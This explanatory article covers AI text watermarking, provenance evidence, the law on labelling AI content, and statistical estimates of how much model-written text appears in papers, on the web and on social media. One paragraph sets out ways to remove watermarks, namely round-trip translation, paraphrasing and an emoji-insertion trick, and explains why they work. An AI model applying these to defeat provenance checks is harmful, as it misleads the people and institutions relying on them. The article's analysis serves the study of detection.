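OpenAI built a text watermark years before it used one. According to Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, OpenAI's leaders mainly feared that customers would leave for a competitor that didn't watermark its text. European law has since reduced that risk by requiring every provider in the EU market to mark AI content. By August 2026, about 190 organisations, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking such content, though signatories may not yet mark all their text.

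| Provider | Text with a watermark | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | Few outsiders |
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible bodies such as regulators, media, researchers and educational organisations, plus some business customers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU, in stages since October 2026; elsewhere only for software customers who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

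Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, including several from before August 2026. Six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

The resident in England wrote the letter with ChatGPT, which doesn't mark text there by default. Claude would have marked it, but the council would still have needed Anthropic's permission to check for the mark.

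Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own figures for its textGrain watermarking method at a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. The watermark was substantially harder to detect in mathematics texts. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

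Suppose 200 of the 1,000 letters a council receives come from ChatGPT with the watermark on. If nobody edits them, a detector with 80% sensitivity flags 160 of them and 8 of the 800 human letters, so 95% of its flags are right. If the senders change a quarter of the words in the ChatGPT letters, the detector flags only 34 of them and the same 8 human letters, so 81% of its flags are right. But ChatGPT letters then make up 166 of the 958 without a flag, or 17%, which is barely below the 20% in the whole collection. A flag is therefore useful evidence even when texts are short and edited, but the lack of one is almost no reason to think a person wrote the text.

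textGrain is also harder to detect than some earlier marks for a mathematical reason. It groups the vocabulary into blocks and lets the key influence which block the next token comes from, but it limits how much of the model's randomness the key can replace. The same prompt can then still produce different answers. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out when detection is possible in very long texts. In their model, the share of tokens that keep the mark shrinks as n^(−p) in a text of n tokens, and the model's freedom of choice shrinks as n^(−q). A larger p means more editing, and a larger q means more predictable text.

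- textGrain is detectable if p + q < 1/2.
- Aaronson's scheme is detectable if 2p + q < 1.

If q is 0, the two conditions are the same. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, only Aaronson's scheme is detectable. textGrain's disadvantage therefore appears in predictable text, such as official letters, though the theory can't give a detection rate for a letter of ordinary length. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built a toy scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and stays detectable where textGrain does not, so the weakness comes from textGrain's particular design.

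### What a detected mark means

A watermark records who chose the words. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a resident writes a letter in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the letter carries a full watermark because Claude chose every English word, even though all the concerns in it are the resident's. A letter that the resident writes in their own words, using arguments supplied by Claude, has no watermark.

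Watermarks are less clear evidence of origin when AI has only proofread a text. Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that press officers who use Claude only to clean up their own drafts could end up with an AI watermark in them. Anthropic says a light proofread leaves the mark only in a handful of corrections, which may be too few to detect. This is consistent with how the method works, but few error rates have been published for such mixed text.

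Anthropic also promises that the mark contains nothing about the user, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't confirm this. A provider could give each customer a different key and find out which customer a text came from by trying each key, without adding anything extra to the text.

A watermark is easy to remove. Aaronson lists translating the text into French and back, paraphrasing it with a freely available model, and asking the chatbot to put an emoji between words and then deleting the emojis. The emoji method works because the key acts on each word together with the tokens before it, and deleting the emojis changes those tokens. Most people who paste an AI-written letter have no reason to remove the watermark, so watermarks should work better on casual pasting than on deliberate deception.

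### What survives copying and editing

Watermarks survive copying because they consist of the words themselves. The table compares them with four other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | After copying and pasting as plain text | After the person edits the text | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Intact | Weaker; gone after a full rewrite | A particular provider's model chose many of the words |
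| Search of the provider's logs | Still possible | Finds only passages that still match | The model produced this passage for someone |
| Signed metadata | Lost | Already lost | Which tool made or processed the original file |
| Typing history | Stays in the original document | Records edits in that document | How the text appeared on the page |
| Proof of personhood | Unaffected | Unaffected | A person holds the account |

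A provider could check whether its model wrote a passage by searching a log of the model's output, without putting a watermark in the text. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Tim McCormack sketches a version in which the provider cuts everything its model writes into chunks, computes a digest of each chunk (a short code that changes if the chunk changes) and stores the digests in a database. Anyone could then check a passage against the database.

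An unedited letter would match completely, so the method is attractive for relayed text. But if a person changes a quarter of the words at random, a 20-word chunk has a 0.3% chance of surviving intact (0.75²⁰). A five-word chunk would survive 24% of the time, but people write many of the same five-word phrases on their own. A search by meaning could find paraphrases, but it would produce more false matches and require storing much more about what each text contained.

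The log can also make a person's writing look like the model's. If a resident asks a chatbot to correct two commas in a letter, the chatbot returns the whole letter, and the log records it as the model's output. To detect this, the provider would also have to store what users typed and compare it with the outputs.

That is part of a larger privacy problem, because the provider has to keep some record of every private conversation for as long as anyone might want to check a text. McCormack thinks digests could protect confidentiality even if they were public. Digests hide long, unusual passages well, but someone who can guess a short one can test the guess. An employer who suspected that a worker had asked a chatbot for a resignation letter could try likely sentences until one matched. If the log also linked passages to accounts, the police or a court could ask the provider to identify the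 writer as well as check whether its chatbot produced the text.

Signed metadata works well for files. Under C2PA, an industry standard, a tool attaches a note about the file's origin and signs it cryptographically. Anthropic attaches such notes to images, and OpenAI's *EU AI Act* describes a similar system for images and audio. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude's new text watermark works, flags its limitations* notes that plain text has no space for metadata. When the resident pastes a letter into the council's web form as plain text, the form receives only the characters, and any signed note stays with the original file.

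Text pasted with its formatting can keep traces of its origin, because the clipboard may hold hidden code from the chatbot's page. A provider could also hide a message in invisible characters. Pasting as plain text removes the code, and ordinary text-cleaning software can remove the characters.

Writers can offer a document's typing history as evidence that they wrote it. A history that shows an hour of typing, deletions and revisions supports the claim that a person composed the text, though someone could also retype a chatbot's answer from another window. A letter that appeared all at once looks pasted, but the writer may have drafted it in a notes app. The history is most useful to a writer who is accused of using AI and chooses to share it. A council that demanded one from every resident would be asking them to let software record their writing process.

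Proof of personhood is a credential showing that a real person holds an account, ideally without revealing who that person is. It might be issued after a check of an identity document, perhaps, or an iris scan. Like a bot check, it can't show who wrote a text, but limiting each person to one credential would help with large volumes of text from the same person. If one resident sent more than 500 objections, as happened in the Midlands, a council could see that they came from the same person and count them as one view.

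### The open-weight gap

Watermarks and logs depend on a provider that runs the model. *PostMark* (2024) explains that most watermarking methods need access to the model's internal scores for each token, so only the company serving the model can apply them. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, users control the software that picks the tokens, so they can switch a watermark off. No company has a log of what the model writes on a private computer.

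*PostMark* offers a partial solution by watermarking text after it is written. Its software selects words that fit the text's meaning and has a second model work them in. This doesn't require the original model's internal scores, so someone other than the provider can add the mark. But a person who chose an open-weight model to avoid detection would have no reason to add it. Open-weight models can also paraphrase marked text from ChatGPT or Claude, which weakens the large providers' watermarks.

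### What the law requires of the person who pastes

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark their systems' output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format, so far as this is technically feasible. This doesn't apply where a system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover Article 50, but the duty doesn't pass to a private user who turns the watermark off.

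The other group consists of organisations and professionals that use AI. The news site Silicon Canals explains that they must disclose deepfakes and unreviewed AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Act exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control, provided someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a water company must label an unreviewed chatbot article about pollution, but not one that an editor has checked and the company takes editorial responsibility for.

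The Act's disclosure duty doesn't apply to anyone who uses AI in a "personal non-professional activity", which would include a resident who pastes AI-written text into an objection to new homes near their house. A consultant who writes objections for paying clients is acting professionally, but even then the duty covers only text published to inform the public.

The EU has also changed some compliance dates. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* reports that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rules. Duties to make different providers' watermark detectors work together start on 2 February 2027. Until the detectors work together, an officer with a letter of unknown origin would have to ask each provider separately. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice that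 accompanies Article 50 commit to offering detection, but according to Nemecek and colleagues, the code doesn't set up a shared test or an independent auditor.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require users who publish AI-generated content on online platforms to declare it and to use the platform's labelling function. This covers a private person who pastes a chatbot's answer into a public post, but probably not someone who sends it to an office in a letter. AI providers must add visible labels in certain cases and hidden ones in file metadata, and platforms must check for the metadata. Pasted text has no metadata, so platforms have to rely on the user's declaration or on other signs that a model wrote the post.

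California's AI Transparency Act applies to large AI providers and covers images, video and audio, but not text. The Act therefore does not require a chatbot's provider, or a person who pastes its answer, to label the text. Aaronson had hoped California would require every company to start watermarking text at the same time.

### Wikipedia's rules for its editors

A community can regulate the people who post even where the law doesn't. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia allowed editors to nominate suspected AI-generated articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual week or so of discussion. Typical evidence includes invented references and leftover phrases addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Editors can check this evidence without a detector, and it shows that the poster didn't read the text carefully.

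In March 2026 the community went further and banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. It made two exceptions, allowing editors to copyedit their own writing with a model and to machine-translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. Whether text is allowed therefore depends on where its content came from, so a translated article can be acceptable even if software chose every word.

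Wikipedia can't easily tell how many editors comply, because someone who pastes a model's text and removes the obvious signs looks much like someone who obeyed the rule. Its later measures suggest that pasting remained a problem. In September 2026 it introduced a filter for possible AI-sourced citations and a warning that appears when an editor pastes text with a chatbot's metadata still attached. The warning reaches editors before anyone has to accuse them, but it doesn't appear if they paste the same words as plain text.

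## Estimating the share of model text in a collection

An officer may be able to estimate how many of 1,000 letters came from a chatbot without being able to tell whether a particular letter did. Once someone has measured a detector's error rates, the number of mistakes it will make is fairly predictable, even though nobody can predict which letters it will get wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of human letters, the officer can expect about 10 false flags per 1,000 human letters and subtract them from the number flagged.

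### Correcting the flag rate

A detector flags some model texts correctly and some human texts by mistake, so the share of texts it flags is:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the error correction:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 10% of 10,000 letters. The estimated share written by a model is (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 11.4%, which is about 1,139 letters. The detector caught 911 of these, missed 228 and wrongly flagged 89 human letters. The estimated total is right even though the detector misclassified 317 letters.

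Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of people have a disease when the test for it is imperfect. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails if the test is equally likely to be positive for people with and without the disease, because the denominator is then zero. Likewise, a detector that flags human and model texts equally often can't be used to estimate the share of model text in a collection.

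### Taking the measurement

The council has to decide what to count before it chooses error rates. The detector flagged 27.2% of the 1,000 letters in the earlier example. Correcting that figure with the detector's error rates for relayed text (90% sensitivity and 11.5% false positives) gives a prevalence of 20%. Using its rates for any help from a model (65% and 2%) gives 40%. Each estimate is correct for its own definition. The council also has to choose a unit, such as a letter or a sentence, and a cut-off score, and use the same unit and cut-off when it measures the error rates.

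A council can run a detector on all its letters, but the web is too large to check in full and has to be sampled. A simple random sample works if every group of interest is common enough to appear in it. Visokay and colleagues wanted to compare well-connected websites with obscure ones, but the best-connected group contained only about 900 domains, so they included all of those and a random sample of the rest. They then weighted the results by the actual number of pages in each group, because otherwise the well-connected sites would have counted far too much.

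False positives are the easier error to measure, because almost any flag on a text from before 2022 is a mistake. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram model's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of human text in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. The 4.5% rate is the one to use, since those pages came from the same source as the new ones. To check that the flagged pages weren't early model text, the researchers ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged.

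To measure how much model text a detector misses, researchers need text they know a model wrote, since old text can't show this. Ideally, it should come from a model that people were using when the collection was written. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She (2026) had four models rewrite sections of ten papers. Pangram's detector labelled every section rewritten by three of the models as fully AI-generated, but only seven of the ten abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT 5.1, which was new at the time.

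Tests also overstate a detector's sensitivity if the test texts resemble its training data. When Visokay and colleagues excluded such texts, the open model's sensitivity to fully AI-generated English fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. Using the higher figure would have made their prevalence estimates about a fifth too low. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a study of papers on the preprint server arXiv, assumed that its detectors missed nothing, so any misses would make its estimates too low.

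The last step is to state the uncertainty. If the 10% flag rate comes from a random sample of 1,000 letters, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 9% to 14% for the corrected prevalence. Uncertainty in the detector's error rates widens that range. Suppose the council estimated its 1% false positive rate from 100 old letters, one of which the detector flagged. The true rate could plausibly be from almost zero to about 5%, which would put prevalence anywhere from 12.5% down to 6.7%. The council could reduce this uncertainty by checking more old letters, whereas checking more new ones would reduce only the sampling error.

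*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that most of the standard interval methods it tests treat the error rates as known, which ignores the uncertainty in those rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by repeating the correction 10,000 times, each time with a resampled collection and newly drawn error rates. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates form the interval.

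### When error rates differ between groups

Using one pair of error rates for a mixed collection can produce a badly wrong estimate. The open Pangram model wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, but 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered many of them.

Suppose half the pages in a collection are English-only and half are bilingual, and a researcher uses the average false positive rate, 16.5%, for both groups. Suppose also that the detector would catch 72% of model text in either group, and that all the model text is in the English-only pages.

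| | English-only pages | Bilingual pages |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 20% | 0% |
| Flag rate | 18% | 28.5% |
| Estimate using the average false positive rate | 3% | 22% |
| Estimate using each group's own rate | 20% | 0% |

Using the average rate reverses the comparison. The estimate for the whole collection is 12%, close to the true 10%, so the researcher would not notice the problem from the total. The total can also be wrong if the mix of pages changes. If bilingual pages grew to 70% of the collection, the average rate would give an estimate of 9% even if nobody used a model.

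Visokay and colleagues therefore let the false positive rate vary with a page's language, length, type of domain and position in the web's link network. They could not vary sensitivity by language in the same way. They used a single figure of 36% for all non-English pages, although more than half of these were in languages missing from their test collections.

### Counting words instead of flagging texts

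Researchers can also estimate prevalence without a detector, by counting marker words. These are words that models use much more often than people did before 2023, such as "delve". *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) searched systematically for words that had suddenly become more common in scientific abstracts. Two of its authors and a colleague built on the resulting list of 379 words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, use four quantities:

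- q is the share of texts that contain a marker word now.
- p is the share that would contain it if nobody used a model.
- r is the share of model-assisted texts that contain it.
- β is the share of texts that are model-assisted, which is what they want to know.

The texts with the word are a mixture of human and model-assisted ones, so q = (1 − β)p + βr. Rearranging gives:

β = (q − p) ÷ (r − p)

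This is the error correction again, with the word as the detector, p as its false positive rate and r as its sensitivity. Researchers can count q and estimate p by extending the word's trend from 2018–2022. They can't observe r, but it can't exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible and β as small as possible:

β ≥ (q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", while the earlier trend predicted 33%. On that trend, 67 of every 100 abstracts would have lacked the word, but 17 of those gained it. Even if models put "these" in every abstract they wrote or edited, they must have written or edited at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of all abstracts.

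The true share could be much higher. If only 60% of model-assisted abstracts contain "these", the same counts imply that 63% of all abstracts are model-assisted. A set of words gives a tighter bound, because a model-assisted text that lacks one of them will probably contain another. In the invented example below, half of all texts are model-assisted. Each marker word appears in 2% of human texts and 20% of model-assisted ones, independently of the others.

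| Words in the set | Human texts with at least one | Model-assisted texts with at least one | All texts with at least one | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% | 54% | 43% |
| 20 | 33% | 99% | 66% | 49% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 100% | 99.1% | 50% |

With a very large set of words, nearly every human text also contains at least one of them, which makes the estimate sensitive to small errors in the human baseline. With 200 words, an error of half a percentage point in that baseline would move the estimate to 30% or 61%.

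Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried word sets of different sizes, starting with the rarest words. They discarded sets that gave a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and took the highest remaining bound as their estimate of β. In simulated collections of 100,000 texts, this estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share. However, the simulation used the correct human baseline, so it tested the choice of words but not whether old trends can be extended to 2025.

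### Results for biomedical papers

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1.19 million English-language papers from PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical research. The estimated share of full papers with signs of model assistance was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. By December 2025 it had reached 89%. A model is more likely to use a marker word in a long section, so the researchers also compared random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract.

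| Part of the paper, December 2025 | Whole part | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper, without the abstract | 89% | 40% |

The 89% includes any paper in which a model left a marker word, even if the model edited only one paragraph, so it is not the share of papers that models wrote. The estimate for a random passage is less than half as high. The method can't separate relayed text from model-assisted text, so the figure covers both.

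The estimates varied widely by country. In 2025 they were 85% for South Korea, 82% for China, 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The combined estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest of the world. Much of the difference probably reflects translation and language editing. Some of the country estimates are probably too low, because they used one fixed set of words, which gave 68% for the whole collection instead of 77%.

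Richard She's study of 2025 papers found model text in only 12.4%. A paper counted only if the detector classified a passage of several hundred words as AI-written, which excludes most light editing. The study covered 13 well-known journals and left out the methods sections. The detector found no AI passages in 1,000 papers from 2021, so false positives can't explain much of the result. The studies' totals differ, but the order of countries is the same. In She's data, the share was 32% for South Korea, 26% for China and 7.4% for the United States. Comparisons between groups may therefore be more reliable than either total.

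A simpler word count also gives lower figures. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) searched the full text of papers from all fields. Gray predicted word use in 2024 by projecting forward each word group's fastest yearly growth before 2023. About 730,000 more papers than predicted, or 12% of all papers published that year, contained at least two of eight marker words. Pairs of colour words, which models are not expected to overuse, showed no surplus. The 12% is a conservative lower bound because it corresponds to q − p without the division that tightens the bound.

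### The mixture model

Another way to deal with the unknown r is to have a model write comparable texts and count the words in them. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews at AI conferences:

1. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT, then gave a language model the same papers and reviewing instructions and had it write reviews.
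2. For each adjective, they counted the share of human sentences and the share of model sentences that contained it.
3. For each sentence in the new reviews, they used these shares to compute how probable its adjectives were if a person wrote it, P, and if a model wrote it, Q.
4. They found the share of model sentences, α, that made the whole collection most probable. This is the α that maximises the sum of log((1 − α)P + αQ) over all sentences.

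The calculation can be done by hand with a single word. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences, 10% of model sentences and 2.8% of sentences in the collection. Then α, the share of model sentences in the collection, is (2.8 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 20%. Using many words makes the estimate more stable.

In test mixtures of old human reviews and model-written ones, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. On reviews from the conference that supplied the training data, the largest error was 1.8 points, compared with 6.2 points for the best of the detectors tested. The researchers estimated that models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews at four conferences held after ChatGPT's release.

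*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 1.12 million papers. The researchers had a model outline human-written paragraphs and then write full paragraphs from the outlines, which kept the content about the same. They estimated that by September 2024, models had substantially modified 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts. The estimate for November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, was 2.4%, which is probably the method's false positive level. They also found that the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones.

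The estimate depends on the prompt used to generate the model's reference texts. If a different prompt produced "pivotal" in only 6% of model sentences, the same 2.8% in the new collection would imply an α of 36% instead of 20%. A prompt that changes the wording less gives a higher estimate, because it takes more model text to explain the same shift.

In *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, Geng and Trotta (2024) used GPT-3.5 with the prompt "revise the following sentences" and estimated that about 35% of computer science abstracts in January 2024 were in ChatGPT's style. The outline method gave about 18% for February. Geng and Trotta counted abstracts while the other team counted sentences, but the different prompts probably explain part of the gap. When Geng and Trotta tested their method on text from a prompt asking ChatGPT to rewrite a paragraph from an academic paper,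 most of the estimates were too high.

*Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) shows how much revisions of the same abstracts can vary with the prompt. Five of its prompts shortened the abstracts by over 25%, while a more comprehensive one shortened them by a little over 10%. Nobody knows which prompts scientists use, so no single reference text is correct. A careful study would report estimates for several prompts and models.

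### When people's own vocabulary changes

All of these methods compare new text with human writing from before ChatGPT. If people now write differently without a model's help, that baseline is wrong. Researchers will overestimate model use if people pick up "pivotal" from chatbots and use it themselves, and underestimate it if people avoid "delve" because it looks like AI. Detectors have the same problem, because a false positive rate measured on text from 2021 may be too low for people who have started to write like models.

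Publicity has clearly changed how often some words are used. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in arXiv abstracts after March and April 2024, when researchers identified them as signs of ChatGPT. Writers may have stopped using the words, or they may have deleted them from a model's drafts. Either habit leads to an underestimate; deleting the words does so by lowering r without changing the human baseline. Gray instead used less publicised words whose use had kept rising.

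Small changes in the baseline can change the estimate a great deal. In 2025, 95% of papers contained at least one word from Holzwarth and colleagues' fixed set. Their estimate of 68% implies a baseline of about 84%, the share of papers that would have contained one of the words without models. If people had adopted enough of the words in their own writing to raise the baseline to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%.

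The problem is worst where people already used these words often. If the human baseline were two points higher than the researchers assumed, the estimate for South Korea would fall only from 85% to about 84%, but the estimate for the United Kingdom would fall from 28% to about zero. The UK estimate already has a standard error of seven points, so it is weak evidence about how many British authors use models.

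Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may be copying or avoiding models' words, and cite evidence of copying in speech. They believe these changes are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing by models. They point out that their estimates broadly agree with surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents used a model for writing assistance. That agreement is only a rough check, because surveys count people, and a paper can have many authors.

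Words that models avoid may be a better check than words they overuse. Geng and Trotta found that the frequency of "is" and "are" in arXiv abstracts each fell by more than 10% in 2023. When GPT-3.5 revised computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT, the two words fell by 14% and 17%. Few people would deliberately copy a chatbot's habit of avoiding "is", and someone hiding a model's help is less likely to restore missing uses of "is" than to delete "delve". People could still pick up the habit without noticing. To measure the human baseline directly, researchers would need new writing from people they had watched work without a model.

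## How much model text has been found, and where

Scientific papers are fairly easy to study because archives keep them in full and record when they appeared. For the rest of the web, researchers have mostly relied on detectors, and their estimates of the AI-written share run from 10% to about 50%. Estimates for social media range from about 5% of posts on Reddit to 42% on LinkedIn. Many of these gaps are partly due to differences in what each study counted.

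### The public web

Visokay and colleagues carried out the largest study, in October 2026. They used detectors to score 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026, and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

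Their 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the real uncertainty because it assumes that the detectors' error rates changed once, around the start of 2022, and then stayed the same. When they let the false positive rate drift gradually in a small pilot, the estimate for the end of the period ranged from 9% to 22%. If flags increase, the data alone aren't enough to tell whether the web contains more model text or the detector is making more mistakes, as it might if people had started to write like models. A second, independent detector could help separate the two, but Binoculars, which they also ran on pages containing English, flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Pangram's open model flagged. The 24% estimate therefore depends mostly on one detector. Studies with other detectors also found a steep rise after 2022, so the doubt is about the level and the recent pace of the increase.

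Model text is most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number of links from other well-linked sites. On the highest-ranked sites, such as Mozilla, the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages contained model text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest-ranked group, which includes 90% of all sites. Sites in the bottom two groups include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Those two groups hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the increase in model text since December 2021.

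Someone browsing the web therefore probably sees less model text than the 24% average. Over the whole period, the most central sites had about 4% of the pages, but a person clicking links at random would spend about 30% of their time on them.

The estimates also vary by language and type of site. In August 2026 they were 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English, though the second figure is unreliable because the detector misses most non-English model text. By type of site, the estimates were about 30% for .com addresses, 15% for .org, and 6% for both .edu and .gov.

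Pew Research Center reported a much lower total in August 2026. It took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more on Pangram's open model, without correcting for errors. In July 2026, 10% of pages reached that score. The ranking by type of site was much the same, with about 9% for .com, 5% for .org and 1% for .edu and .gov. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

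Two other studies grouped material by when it first appeared. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) aimed to sample 10,000 newly archived addresses from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, with at most one per site. They ran a commercial Pangram detector on the longest paragraph of each English page, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35% of the new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

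Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite, a marketing agency, ran three detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) on the articles and averaged the shares they classified as mainly AI-written. The average reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite suggests growth stopped because publishers found that such articles do badly in search results, but it didn't test that explanation in this study.

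### Why the web figures differ

Old pages explain much of the gap between Pew Research Center's figures of 10% for all pages and 35% for new ones. A snapshot contains pages from many years, including years before ChatGPT existed. If 35% of new pages contain model text and no old ones do, a total of 10% means that about 29% of pages are new (0.10/0.35). This assumes that undated pages resemble dated ones, which is doubtful because, as Pew warns, the few pages with a date are not a random subset.

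Pew and Dolezal et al. both found a share of 35%, but the match is partly a coincidence. The Dolezal figure covers pages that were new in mid-2025, while Pew's covers dated pages from ChatGPT's release to July 2026, including 2023, when fewer new pages contained model text. The samples also differ. Sampling one address per site gives a dog-walking service as much weight as a national newspaper, which probably raises the share.

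Graphite's figure for the same months of 2025 is higher, at about 50%, because it counted only articles. Companies that want more visitors have more reason to mass-produce articles than other new pages, such as shop listings, contact forms and opening hours. Graphite's definition of AI text is stricter than the others because it excludes pages that a model only lightly edited. But that made little difference in its sample, where GPTZero labelled 6.4% of articles as mixed and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%.

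Correcting for detector errors lowers Graphite's latest figure only slightly, from 49.9% to 49.6%. Graphite's three detectors wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 1.1% of articles that Graphite generated with models. The true miss rate may be higher, because Graphite didn't test articles that a model drafted and a person then rewrote.

The hardest gap to explain is between Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages. Both teams sampled Common Crawl in the summer of 2026 and relied mainly on the same open detector. A rough calculation closes part of the gap:

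1. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also catches 72.5% of model text, as it did in Visokay and colleagues' tests of fully AI-generated English, the corrected share is (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.725 − 0.01), or 12.6%.
2. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as menus and login screens, and about 58% of pages remained. If all the model text is on those pages, the share among them is 12.6 ÷ 0.58, or about 22%.

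That still leaves a gap of 11 percentage points. Visokay and colleagues made a similar comparison in the other direction and calculated that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. This whole range is above Pew's 10%, although they describe it as bracketing that figure. Some of the gap may come from the different cut-offs, and some from the text itself, since Pew used Common Crawl's text-only version of each page, which can include menus and footers.

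The studies also seem to disagree about the trend, because Graphite's share has been flat since early 2025 while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth. Both can be right, because the share of model text on the whole web can rise while its share of new pages stays flat. Suppose a web starts with 1,000 human-written pages, 200 random pages are replaced every year, and models write half of the new ones. The share of model text is 10% after one year, 18% after two and 24% after three. But the yearly gain shrinks from 10 points to 8 to 6, so something else must have changed for growth to speed up. Businesses may have started to use models for pages other than articles, or the detector's false positive rate may have risen.

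### Social media

The web studies leave out short texts and pages behind logins, so they provide almost no evidence about social media. The largest recent figures come from two companies that sell detectors. Both collected their data through browser extensions that check posts as a user scrolls. People choose to install these extensions, so neither sample is random.

Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, reports Pangram's data on 1,002,627 posts and comments of more than 50 words. Users who had agreed to share their scans encountered these items between late April and early July 2026. Pangram flagged 13.8% of all items as AI, and 26% of the items over 250 words. On LinkedIn, it flagged more than 40% of long posts as fully AI-generated. LinkedIn supplied a third of all items but 62% of the flagged ones, so Pangram flagged about 26% of LinkedIn items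 overall.

Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items in the sample, and people wrote 98.1% of those replies. Of the Reddit posts that start a discussion, 11.6% were AI-written. A post was about five times as likely to be AI-written as a reply of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. On LinkedIn, comments were slightly more likely to be AI-written than posts of the same length.

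Whether to count edited text matters much more for long articles on X than for Graphite's web articles. Pangram labelled 24% of X articles as fully AI-generated and another 23% as AI-assisted or mixed, so including edited text raises the share to 47%.

From July to October, GPTZero flagged 18% of posts on five platforms as AI and another 3% as mixed (Cui, 2026, *Scrolling through ghosts*). The company published these results itself on 3 December 2026.

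| Platform | Posts that GPTZero flagged as AI |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% |
| Facebook | 25% |
| X | 13% |
| Reddit | about 5% |
| YouTube | about 5% |

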